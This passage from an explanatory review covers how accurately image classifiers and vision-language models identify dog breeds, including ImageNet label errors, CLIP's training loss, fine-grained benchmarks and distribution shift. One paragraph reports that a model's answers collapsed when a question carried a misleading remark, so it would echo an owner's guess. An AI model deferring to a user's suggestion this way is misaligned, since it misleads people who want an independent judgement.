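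If 12 per cent of the labels are wrong, a system that never makes a mistake can match at most 88 per cent of them. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, matches 90.7 per cent. It must therefore match at least about 1,400 labels that the annotators rejected. Either it has learned some of ImageNet's errors, or some of the rejected labels were right.

The table compares EVA-02 with two models that depend less on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4 is a later OpenAI model, and SigLIP 2 matches pictures with text. The first two columns cover every photograph with at least one valid class. The last covers the 2,763 photographs whose only valid class differs from the original label.

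| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The three models rank in the opposite order in the last column from the first. We would expect this if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's errors, although it is still the most accurate of the three overall. The new labels may also favour the other two models, because the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which is similar to SigLIP, and later from models that answer in words. Volkov and colleagues accept that these suggestions may have influenced some decisions.

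Neither project shows how many labels are wrong in Stanford Dogs, because its photographs come from ImageNet's training set. EfficientNet-B7 scored 93.6 per cent, so at most 6.4 per cent of the test photographs can have wrong labels that the network did not also predict. But the network had already trained on those photographs and labels, so it may have predicted many other wrong labels.

### Can a photograph settle the breed?

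Relabelling helps only if the picture shows enough to identify the animal. The weasel expert could not decide on 30 per cent of the mink photographs, because the picture was poor, the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. A Norwich terrier is similarly hard to identify when its ears are out of sight.

Even people who see a dog in person may misidentify its breed. *A canine identity crisis* (Gunter and colleagues, 2018) compared shelter staff's judgements of 384 dogs with a commercial DNA test that could report up to eight breeds per dog. The main breed staff named matched the most prevalent breed in the DNA result for 56.7 per cent of the dogs. At least one breed they named appeared in the DNA result for 67.7 per cent, but they identified both the primary and the secondary breed for only 40 dogs, or 10.4 per cent. *The role of breed and personality descriptions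 in influencing perceptions* (2025) cites this result alongside earlier work by Olson and colleagues, which found that even dog professionals could not reliably identify breeds by sight.

These figures are not estimates of ImageNet's error rate, since most shelter dogs are mixed. In a sample of 919 dogs from two American shelters, only 4.9 per cent had a single breed in their DNA. Yet purebred dogs made up more than half of the staff's complete matches, so staff were probably much better at recognising them. The benchmarks are supposed to contain only recognisable breeds, but a mixed dog can enter a collection under a breed name if it looks right to whoever posted or checked the picture.

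DNA tests do not always establish a dog's breed either. In *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent samples from 21 dogs to two companies, which sometimes reported different breeds for the same dog. The companies disagreed especially over the American pit bull terrier and the American Staffordshire terrier, which ImageNet puts in a single class.

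A possible defence of ImageNet's dog labels is that some contain information the picture lacks. Kisel and colleagues explain that the first labels came from descriptions and categories at the image source, often Flickr. An owner who posted a photograph there may have known the dog's parents, so an auditor judging by eye could replace a correct label with a wrong one. It is unclear how many labels contain such information, because many pictures came from general web searches and an owner may only be repeating a shelter's guess.

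Even if every label is correct, accuracy is limited when some photographs lack the detail needed to tell breeds apart. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of Norwich and Norfolk terriers, only the ears distinguish them, and 4 per cent of the photographs hide the ears. The best possible system would have to guess on those photographs and would get half of them right on average, so its expected accuracy would be 98 per cent.

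## Can general-purpose vision-language models name breeds?

The breed classifiers in the earlier sections learned a fixed list of breeds from labelled photographs. A vision-language model learns from images and text together and has many other uses. Its training data may include breeds that no benchmark covers, but it may not have been trained specifically to tell a Pembroke from a Cardigan. Its accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. The same model scored 97 per cent in one multiple-choice test on Stanford Dogs and about 79 per cent in another, and it did worse still when it had to name the breed without options.

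### Matching photographs with sentences

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a photograph and its caption have similar embeddings. The captions come from the web, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand.

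The measure of similarity is the cosine. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of photograph *i* and caption *j* is *s*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Each training step takes a batch of *N* photographs with their *N* captions and reduces the contrastive loss:

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ln(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*)) + ln(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/*τ*))]

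Both terms are the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use. The first treats the *N* captions as the classes for a photograph, and the second treats the *N* photographs as the classes for a caption. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

Here are invented similarities for a batch of three pairs, with *τ* = 0.01:

| | "a photo of a Pembroke" | "a photo of a Cardigan" | "a photo of a beagle" |
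|---|---|---|---|
| Pembroke photograph | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Cardigan photograph | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Beagle photograph | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Dividing the first row by *τ* gives 30, 29 and 20, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0. The loss for that row is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. In the Cardigan column, the two corgi photographs tie, so the correct one gets a probability of only 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. The average loss over all three rows and columns is 0.24, nearly all of it from the corgis.

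If a Pembroke corgi were the only dog in a training batch, CLIP's encoders could match it to its caption without learning anything about its ears or tail. A caption such as "our dog on the beach" would not link the image to a breed either. How well CLIP recognises breeds therefore probably depends on how often people name the breed when they post a picture.

To classify a new photograph, a program writes one sentence for each possible breed and picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. If the first row above came from a new photograph, the answer would be Pembroke. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled dog photographs. Adding a breed takes only another sentence. But the result depends on the breed's name, and "A photo of a Cardigan" could also match a picture of a garment.

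In *Fine-R1*, He, Geng and Peng (2026) tested several general-purpose vision-language models on Stanford Dogs, with four candidate breeds for each photograph, so guessing would score 25 per cent. They randomly assigned 72 breeds to training their own model and 48 to testing it on unfamiliar breeds. A large version of CLIP chose correctly for 77.1 per cent of the photographs in the first group and 73.6 per cent in the second. SigLIP, a later model that uses a different loss, scored 86.2 and 84.4 per cent.

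### From an image encoder to a written answer

CLIP can only rank sentences that someone supplies, but a chat model can write its own answer. It does this by connecting an image encoder to a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. LLaVA, a family of open chat models, uses CLIP as its image encoder. The encoder divides a picture 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and produces a token for each. A small network, the connector, converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together.

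It writes the answer one piece at a time. The probability of an answer with pieces *w*₁ to *w*ₘ is:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₘ | image, question) = Πₜ *P*(*w*ₜ | image, question, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose the first piece of a model's answer has probability 0.6 of starting "corgi", 0.3 of starting "Pembroke" and 0.1 of starting "Cardigan". If the model always picks the most probable piece, it will answer "corgi". That answer doesn't show that the model gave Pembroke three times the probability of Cardigan.

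Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then train the combined vision-language model in two stages. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* that LLaVA's first stage trains only the connector between them, using pictures with descriptions. The second stage trains the model to answer questions. If the descriptions in the first stage mention only "a dog", that stage does little to make the connector preserve the details that distinguish breeds.

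Yu, Xie and colleagues measured this loss with a linear probe in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026). A probe is a single linear layer that researchers train on a network's features, using labelled photographs, while the network stays fixed. Its accuracy shows how well weighted sums of the features can separate the classes. On Stanford Dogs, a probe scored 81.2 per cent on the features from LLaVA's encoder but 78.1 per cent after those features had passed through the connector. When the team retrained the connector with text that named the breeds, accuracy after the connector rose to 80.7 per cent.

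The effect on the final answers was smaller. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of LLaVA to give short answers to fine-grained questions. The version with the original connector named 86.5 per cent of the dogs correctly, and the retrained one 87.6 per cent. The original connector had evidently preserved most of the information about breeds.

### Missing information or missing names?

Without such fine-tuning, a chat model can do much worse than the encoder inside it. In the four-choice test by He and colleagues, a version of LLaVA chose the right breed for 45.3 per cent of the photographs in the first group of breeds and 37.2 per cent in the second. CLIP's scores on the same photographs were more than 30 percentage points higher.

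Earlier studies had found similar gaps. According to Pang and colleagues, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models' internal features contained the information needed for classification, but the models needed enough training data to turn it into an answer. They also recognised a class better if it had appeared more often in training. According to Li and Peng's *FIKA-BENCH* (2026), *Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024) attributed the problem to a gap between the information a model extracts from the picture and the information it stores about a category in words.

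The benchmark by Yu and colleagues, called FG-BMK, tests features and answers separately. It has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 fine-grained collections. For the answers, a model has to choose a breed from a list or say whether a proposed breed is right. For the features, the researchers train a linear probe. These are the results for Stanford Dogs:

| Model | Multiple choice | True or false | Linear probe |
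|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.8% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| InternVL3 | 92.0–93.1% | 92.0–92.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.7% | 94.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96.3% | 92.5% | 77.3% |

Yu and colleagues report two slightly different sets of figures for InternVL3's answers, so these are given as ranges. Their figures for LLaVA's probe also differ slightly between experiments.

The probe was more accurate than LLaVA's own answers, even though it had to choose among all 120 breeds, which is harder than choosing from a short list. The features must therefore have contained distinctions that the answers did not reflect. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it learned the breeds from labelled dog photographs, while LLaVA may have seen few pictures with breed names.

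The three newer models do not show this gap on dogs. Yu and colleagues conclude that visual features are still an important limit for common subjects such as dogs, partly because the probes scored lower than the multiple-choice answers. This conclusion is doubtful because the two tests differ so much in difficulty.

A probe that scores below a model's multiple-choice answers does not show that the features lack information, because the probe has to choose among all 120 breeds. The Qwen2.5-VL probe is right 79.1 per cent of the time. Suppose that whenever it is wrong, exactly one other breed scores higher than the right one. If a multiple-choice question offered the right breed and three others drawn at random from the remaining 119, the higher-scoring breed would be among them 3/119, or 2.5 per cent, of the time, and the probe would answer about 99.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Options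 more similar to the right breed would lower that score.

A probe can also underestimate the information in the features. After fine-tuning, LLaVA's short answers were 86.5 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for the probe on LLaVA's encoder. A language model can combine the image tokens in more complicated ways than the probe's weighted sum can.

The evidence that models fail to connect visual features with names is stronger for less familiar subjects. On a collection of 27 aircraft types photographed from above, the probe for Qwen3-VL scored 96.0 per cent, but the model answered only 71.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. Fine-tuning on specialised subjects improved the answers substantially, which suggests that the models had not learned to match the aircraft's names to their appearance.

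Yu and colleagues also found that models recognise some categories far better than others. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from nearly 90 per cent for some birds to about 30 per cent for others. After fine-tuning on the same number of examples for each species, its accuracy was consistently high, so the model could learn the species it had previously recognised poorly. The closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash were similarly uneven across categories on Stanford Dogs and other collections.

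GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash are the newest closed models in FG-BMK. No study in this section tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and the older models' scores are not a reliable guide to theirs. Dedicated classifiers were still ahead of the models Yu and colleagues tested. They list a specialised system from 2022 at 97.3 per cent on Stanford Dogs, compared with 90.5 for a linear classifier on a vision-language model's visual features and 86.5 for a fine-tuned chat model. The specialised system's score may be partly due to ImageNet pre-training on the test photographs, as earlier records probably were.

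A chat model's answer also depends on the wording of the question. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about birds fell from 71.5 to 28.7 per cent when Yu and colleagues added a misleading remark about the species, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell less, from 74.0 to 63.0 per cent. The test used birds, but a dog owner who says "I think he's a Norfolk" could also get agreement instead of an independent opinion.

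### With and without a list of breeds

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options show how specific the answer should be and rule out nearly every other breed. The difficulty also depends on which wrong options are offered. A photograph of a Pembroke corgi is easy to classify if the alternatives are a pug, a beagle and a Saluki, and much harder if one of them is a Cardigan corgi. This may be why the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.7 per cent in Yu and colleagues' test but only about 79 per cent over all 120 breeds in He and colleagues' test.

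Pang and colleagues created FROW, a benchmark that gives the model no list of answers to choose from. They took one test photograph for each of 859 categories from six collections, including Stanford Dogs. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to write questions that require the model to recognise the subject first. For a photograph of a Chihuahua, for example, the question is what the breed typically weighs. GPT-4o filtered out poor questions, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

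A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each answer for recognition and for facts. Recognition earns 2 points for the exact category, 1 for a correct but broader one and 0 for a wrong one, so for a Pembroke, "corgi" should earn 1 point and "Cardigan" 0. The facts in the answer earn up to 3 points. The final score is the average of the two parts, converted to a percentage, so it is not the share of dogs that a model identified. On 300 sampled answers, the average difference between human and GPT-4o marks was within 1 per cent, as was the average difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini marks.

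GPT-4o was almost perfect on multiple-choice questions about the six collections, but scored only 62.8 per cent on FROW's dog questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.0, InternVL 2.5 24.9 and LLaVA-1.5 19.5. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test used at most 120 dog photographs, so the differences between the top three are uncertain. The small sample is less likely to explain the drop from the multiple-choice results, although part of that drop may come from factual errors.

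Pang and colleagues added fine-grained questions and descriptions based on Wikipedia to the training data, and removed questions identical to those in the benchmark. LLaVA's score on dogs rose from 19.5 to 53.0 per cent and InternVL's from 24.9 to 57.2. Both models improved without a new design, so their low scores were probably due to too little training in naming breeds.

He and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they tested models on the same collection with and without four candidates. They counted an open answer as correct only if it contained the dataset's name for the breed. This is strict, since a model that calls a Japanese spaniel a "Japanese Chin" gets no credit for a correct answer. These are the results for dogs, where "other breeds" are the 48 that the researchers left out when they trained Fine-R1, their own model:

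| Model | Four choices, training breeds | Four choices, other breeds | Open answer, training breeds | Open answer, other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion weights | 54.3% | 48.8% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 70.5% | 67.1% | 51.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 80.2% | 77.5% | 68.9% | 49.0% |
| Fine-R1, 3 billion | 87.9% | 80.9% | 73.5% | 49.8% |

Every model did worse without the list, and the larger Qwen model lost 28 points on the second group of breeds. That group was harder to name even for models not involved in Fine-R1's training, possibly because the breeds' official names are less common.

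He and colleagues also used a more lenient score for open answers. It compares the text embeddings of the answer *c*, the correct breed *c*\* and the general category *ĉ*, which for dogs is "dog":

score = max(0, (Sim(*c*, *c*\*) − Sim(*ĉ*, *c*\*)) / (1 − Sim(*ĉ*, *c*\*)))

If "dog" has a similarity of 0.6 to "Pembroke" and "corgi" has a similarity of 0.8, the answer "corgi" scores (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This scoring gives credit for synonyms and near misses. But it can also give credit for the wrong breed if its name has an embedding similar to that of the correct name, so a high score does not show that the model can tell similar-looking breeds apart.

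### Training a model to compare candidates

Fine-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL that He and colleagues trained to reason in writing before it answers. It describes the animal, lists a few candidate breeds, compares them and chooses one. To teach this format, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write worked examples from one photograph per category. They kept 404 with correct conclusions and fine-tuned the smaller model on them.

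The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each question and training makes the successful ones more likely. He and colleagues used only four photographs per category and arranged them in groups of three. A group built around a photograph of a Pembroke would also include another Pembroke and a dog of the most similar other breed, perhaps a Cardigan.

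The second Pembroke helps with variation within the breed. The model answers the same question about both Pembrokes, and training uses the rewards for all the answers together. The Cardigan helps with the small differences between breeds. For an answer *o* to question *q*, the method computes this ratio:

*g* = *P*(*o* | *q*, Pembroke photograph) / *P*(*o* | *q*, Cardigan photograph)

If the model gives the same answer with probability 0.6 for the Pembroke and 0.5 for the Cardigan, the ratio *g* is only 1.2, so the answer barely depends on which dog is in the picture. If the second probability were 0.1, *g* would be 6. Training adds a term that pushes the two sets of probabilities apart.

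The gains on dogs were large. The version with 3 billion weights improved by about 14 points on four-choice questions about breeds outside the training set and by 13 points on open ones. The version with 7 billion weights scored 90.1 per cent on four-choice questions about the training breeds and 89.7 per cent on those about the others, ahead of SigLIP's 86.2 and 84.4. Memorising the training breeds cannot explain the gains on the others, though Qwen2.5-VL may have learned about those breeds in its original training.

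When He and colleagues told the untrained 3-billion-parameter model to think step by step, its average over six collections hardly changed, from 74.7 to 74.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the training categories but lowered it by 6.1 points on other categories.

The researchers then tested three possible reasons for Fine-R1's improvement, using birds:

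- **Better visual features.** A linear probe on the image features scored 84.3 per cent before training and 85.0 after it, so the features had hardly changed.
- **More knowledge about species.** The team checked whether the model's embeddings placed species of the same genus closer together than species of different genera. They found no statistically significant change (*p* = 0.70).
- **Better use of existing knowledge.** The team showed the model a bird and asked whether it belonged to a named species. After training, the model's internal states for correct and incorrect names were easier to separate in a two-dimensional plot.

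He and colleagues conclude that the third explanation is right. The first result supports them because it rules out a large improvement in what the model extracts from the picture. The second result is weaker evidence, since a model could learn which traits distinguish two species without placing their names differently. The plot adds little because we would expect the states for right and wrong names to separate in any model that had become better at such questions. None of the three tests used dogs.

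Descriptions such as "the tail is not long" may also be too vague to separate similar breeds. In *ToolFG*, Xue, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to call small programs that measure the picture, for example by computing the colours of a bird's breast. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which also includes cats, they trained the model on half the breeds. It scored 96.8 per cent on those breeds and 99.7 on the others, compared with 87.5 and 93.3 for the original model.

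Xue and colleagues also trained Fine-R1 under the same conditions. It scored 90.9 and 93.0 per cent, gaining only on the training breeds, so its advantage on unfamiliar breeds may depend on the test. It is also unclear how much the measuring programs helped with pets, because PromptSRC, an earlier method based on CLIP, scored 95.3 and 97.3 per cent without them, and Xue and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately only on birds.

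### When a model may look things up

Li and Peng tested whether models can look up what they do not recognise, much as a person can search for pictures of breeds similar to an unfamiliar dog. The test, FIKA-Bench, has 311 questions about products, nature, transport and culture. Of these, 195 use pictures from public collections, including Stanford Dogs, and 116 use photographs that volunteers took in daily life. There is no separate score for dogs.

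Li and Peng chose questions that models could not already answer from memory. They started with 9,110 photographs from six fine-grained collections and kept 97. Among other checks, they dropped any class on which GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash reached 40 per cent accuracy, and removed photographs whose answers could be found by tracing them to their original dataset through a search. They also corrected 257 of 353 labels in this part of the benchmark, largely because labels that work when a model chooses from a fixed list can be too broad or ambiguous for an open question. Every remaining answer has a web page that supports it.

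The best system, Kimi-K2.6, answered 25.1 per cent of the questions correctly without looking anything up. Li and Peng had deliberately removed the easy subjects, so its score on ordinary ones could be higher. Comparing the same model with and without tools is more informative. The 397-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 scored 18.3 per cent alone and 19.0 per cent with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model search and run other software. The much smaller Qwen3-VL improved from 9.0 to 13.8 per cent with OpenClaw but fell to 8.4 per cent with a similar program, OpenCode.

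Some failures had little to do with vision. With OpenClaw, 90 per cent of the small model's tool calls produced errors, mostly because it tried to call tools that did not exist. But across the four systems that Li and Peng analysed, 54 per cent of wrong answers involved finding the wrong thing or misjudging the visual evidence. Even if a search returns pictures of both kinds of corgi, the model still has to decide which one matches the dog.

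Looking things up helped more when the picture contained something exact to search for. On 43 photographs of aircraft, Qwen3.5 with OpenClaw gave 9 correct answers, which rose to 15 when Li and Peng added a procedure for looking up the registration painted on the aircraft. Photographs of dogs rarely show anything similar, so a search for the breed would usually have to start from the dog's appearance.

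## What happens when the photographs come from somewhere else?

Most of the accuracies reported so far come from test photographs that researchers collected together with the training photographs. In use, a breed classifier has to handle photographs of other dogs, taken with other cameras in other settings. Researchers call this kind of difference between training images and later images a distribution shift.

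For dogs, this can mean one of three things:

- **New photographs.** The breeds are the same, but the pictures come from a different source.
- **New breeds within a known category.** A system that only has to answer "dog" receives a breed that was missing from its training photographs of dogs.
- **Breeds without a name.** A breed classifier receives a dog whose breed is not on its list.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for each image does not, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. New photographs and new breeds of a known animal are covariate shifts. A breed that the system has no label for is a semantic shift, because every answer the system can give is wrong.

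### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating as closely as possible the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers looked at each grid and selected the pictures that fitted the class.

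The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation photographs, so the team could measure selection frequency for old and new pictures in the same way. For each class, they then picked ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and removed wrong labels by hand. This gave 10,000 photographs, on which every network did worse:

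| Network | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* and *S*′ be the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ the much larger sources from which they are samples:

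acc(*S*) − acc(*S*′) = [acc(*S*) − acc(*D*)] + [acc(*D*) − acc(*D*′)] + [acc(*D*′) − acc(*S*′)]

The last bracketed term is the part of the drop due to chance in which new photographs were chosen. With 10,000 photographs, the 95 per cent interval is at most about 1 point either way, so chance cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

Overfitting to the old test set could explain some of the drop in accuracy on new photographs. Researchers had used the same validation photographs for years to decide which designs to keep, so they might have favoured designs that happened to suit those photographs. In that case, later networks should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead they gained slightly more, about 1.11 points on ImageNetV2 for every point on the original set, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This doesn't rule out overfitting that raises every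 network's score on the old set by the same amount. In a lecture titled *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Schmidt reported that an analysis of 120 machine-learning competitions had also found little sign of overfitting from the repeated use of test sets.

That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two sources. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr pictures to show how much the choice of photographs matters. One contained only photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below the original level. The other contained the ten photographs selected most often in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points above the original level. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

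These figures are averages over 1,000 classes, and the drop may be larger or smaller for dogs. ImageNetV2 has only ten photographs of each breed, too few to measure the drop for a single breed. At an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error is about 14 points.

### Did the selection of photographs cause the drop?

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that the new photographs were harder than their selection frequencies suggested. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would recognise a picture. If 60 per cent of all workers would select a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least eight out of ten sampled workers will select it, which makes it look like a match for an easier photograph.

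Errors in the other direction do not cancel this out, because the ImageNet team had already removed most of the unclear pictures from the original set, while the new, unfiltered Flickr set contained many more. A new photograph with eight votes is therefore more likely than an old one with eight votes to be an unclear picture that received extra votes by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. After matching with *n* workers per picture, a share *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) of the new set is distributed like the original photographs, and the rest like the unfiltered pictures. If *α* and *β* are both 2, that share is 10/14, or 71 per cent, with ten workers and 91 per cent with 40.

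To check this on the real photographs, the team had 40 new workers judge each one. On average, workers selected the original photographs 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent, although Recht and colleagues had found the new ones slightly easier. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7 when they used only the 40 votes, and to 3.6, give or take 1.5 points, when they also corrected for the remaining noise.

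Most of the drop therefore probably came from harder photographs. This weakens the claim that networks fail on new pictures of the same difficulty, but they still do worse on harder ones. A dog owner's pictures have not been filtered by annotators' votes, so they may well include more hard cases than ImageNet does.

### Drawings, sketches and damaged photographs

Other test sets change the pictures much more. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ImageNet-C consists of the validation photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial bad weather, each at five strengths. The correct breed label stays the same, though strong blur may hide the details that identify the breed.

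ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A 50-layer ResNet scores only 36.1 per cent on it, according to *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021). *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced the dataset, explains that most ImageNet classes were left out partly because annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from those of Norfolk terriers, so ImageNet-R scores are weak evidence about how well networks distinguish look-alike breeds.

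ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with more than 50,000 hand-drawn sketches, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). But a sketch may not show enough to identify a breed. A pencil drawing, for example, leaves out coat colour, which can help to separate breeds of similar shape. A wrong answer could therefore result from detail missing in the drawing.

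### Dogs on a home camera

A small project from the University of Washington, sponsored by the camera company Wyze, tested breed classifiers on pictures closer to everyday use. Huang, Knox and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Object Recognition Using Wyze Cam*, report these accuracies for two of their networks:

| Network | Stanford Dogs | Google pictures | YouTube pictures | Real-world pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
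| ResNet, 50 layers | 80.4% | 81.8% | 58.0% | 11.4% |
| TransFG | 92.3% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 22.7% |

The scores in each of the last three columns come from only 88 images of 10 breeds, so the ResNet's 11.4 per cent means 10 correct answers. If the images were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 6 to 20 per cent. The images may not be independent, because the team's home-camera data came from video and several images could show the same dog. The poster also reports 9.6 per cent for three other networks, which no whole number of correct answers out of 88 can produce.

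The Stanford Dogs column is uncertain too, because the poster gives its size as 12,000 images, the same as the official training set, without stating whether the networks had trained on them. The gap between 81.8 per cent on Google pictures and 11.4 per cent on real-world ones is still far too large to be chance if the images were reasonably independent. It suggests a classifier can do well on web pictures and fail on a particular set of camera images. The gap does not show how large the drop would be for other cameras or dogs, or whether blur, distance, angle or something else caused it.

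### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose one network scores 80 per cent on ordinary photographs and 75 on shifted ones, and another scores 90 and 76. The second is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue that robustness needs its own measure.

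They first work out how well ordinary networks with a given accuracy do on the shifted photographs. If acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and *β*(acc₁) the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network, its effective robustness is:

*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁)

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet results, *β*(*x*) = 1.11*x* − 20.2, with *x* and *β* in per cent, can serve as a simple baseline. For a network that scores 80 per cent, it gives 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6 per cent.

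| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 80.0% | 75.0% | 68.6% | +6.4 |
| Second example | 90.0% | 76.0% | 79.7% | −3.7 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 |

The real ResNet scores almost exactly what the line predicts on ImageNetV2. Its lower accuracy there does not reduce its effective robustness, because comparable networks drop by the same amount. The figure for the second example is rougher, because no network in the original fit scored above 83 per cent.

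Positive effective robustness can also be misleading. If some change in training reduced this ResNet's scores to 60 and 50 per cent, the line would predict 46.4, and its effective robustness would rise to +3.6 even though it had become worse on both kinds of photograph. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy caused by the new training, which here is 50 − 67 = −17 points. The same pattern appeared in networks trained to withstand tiny computed changes to the pixels. On a test that compares neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, while the relative robustness of the 50-layer ResNets among them averaged −8.5.

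Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks on unaltered images from new sources, with labels that people had checked. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal classifier should too. Most methods for making networks more robust did not help on these images. A network's resistance to artificial damage, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted how well it would handle real photographs from a new source.

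The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections. A ResNet trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. These gains are small compared with a drop of about 11 points. Size alone was not enough, since a network trained on 300 million of Google's pictures scored −0.23.

### Why the accuracies fall on a line

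Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how widely the straight-line relation holds in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of image. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, R² was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On a smaller collection of general objects, training for longer, adding photographs from the same source or changing the network's size moved a model along the line but not off it. Much older methods, such as comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours, followed the same line as deep networks.

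The fit is closest on what statisticians call the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion *a* of the curve below it. The relation is then:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = *u* Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + *v*

where *u* and *v* are the same for all the models.

The earlier example of two breeds with different average ear lengths shows how such a line can arise. If the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the best rule has an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2). Now suppose that three systems measure different traits, with *d* equal to 1, 2 and 4, and that pictures from a new camera double the spread of every measurement. That halves *d* for all three:

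| System | Ordinary accuracy | On the probit scale | Accuracy with new camera | On the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 69.1% | 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.25 |
| *d* = 2 | 84.1% | 1.0 | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| *d* = 4 | 97.7% | 2.0 | 84.1% | 1.00 |

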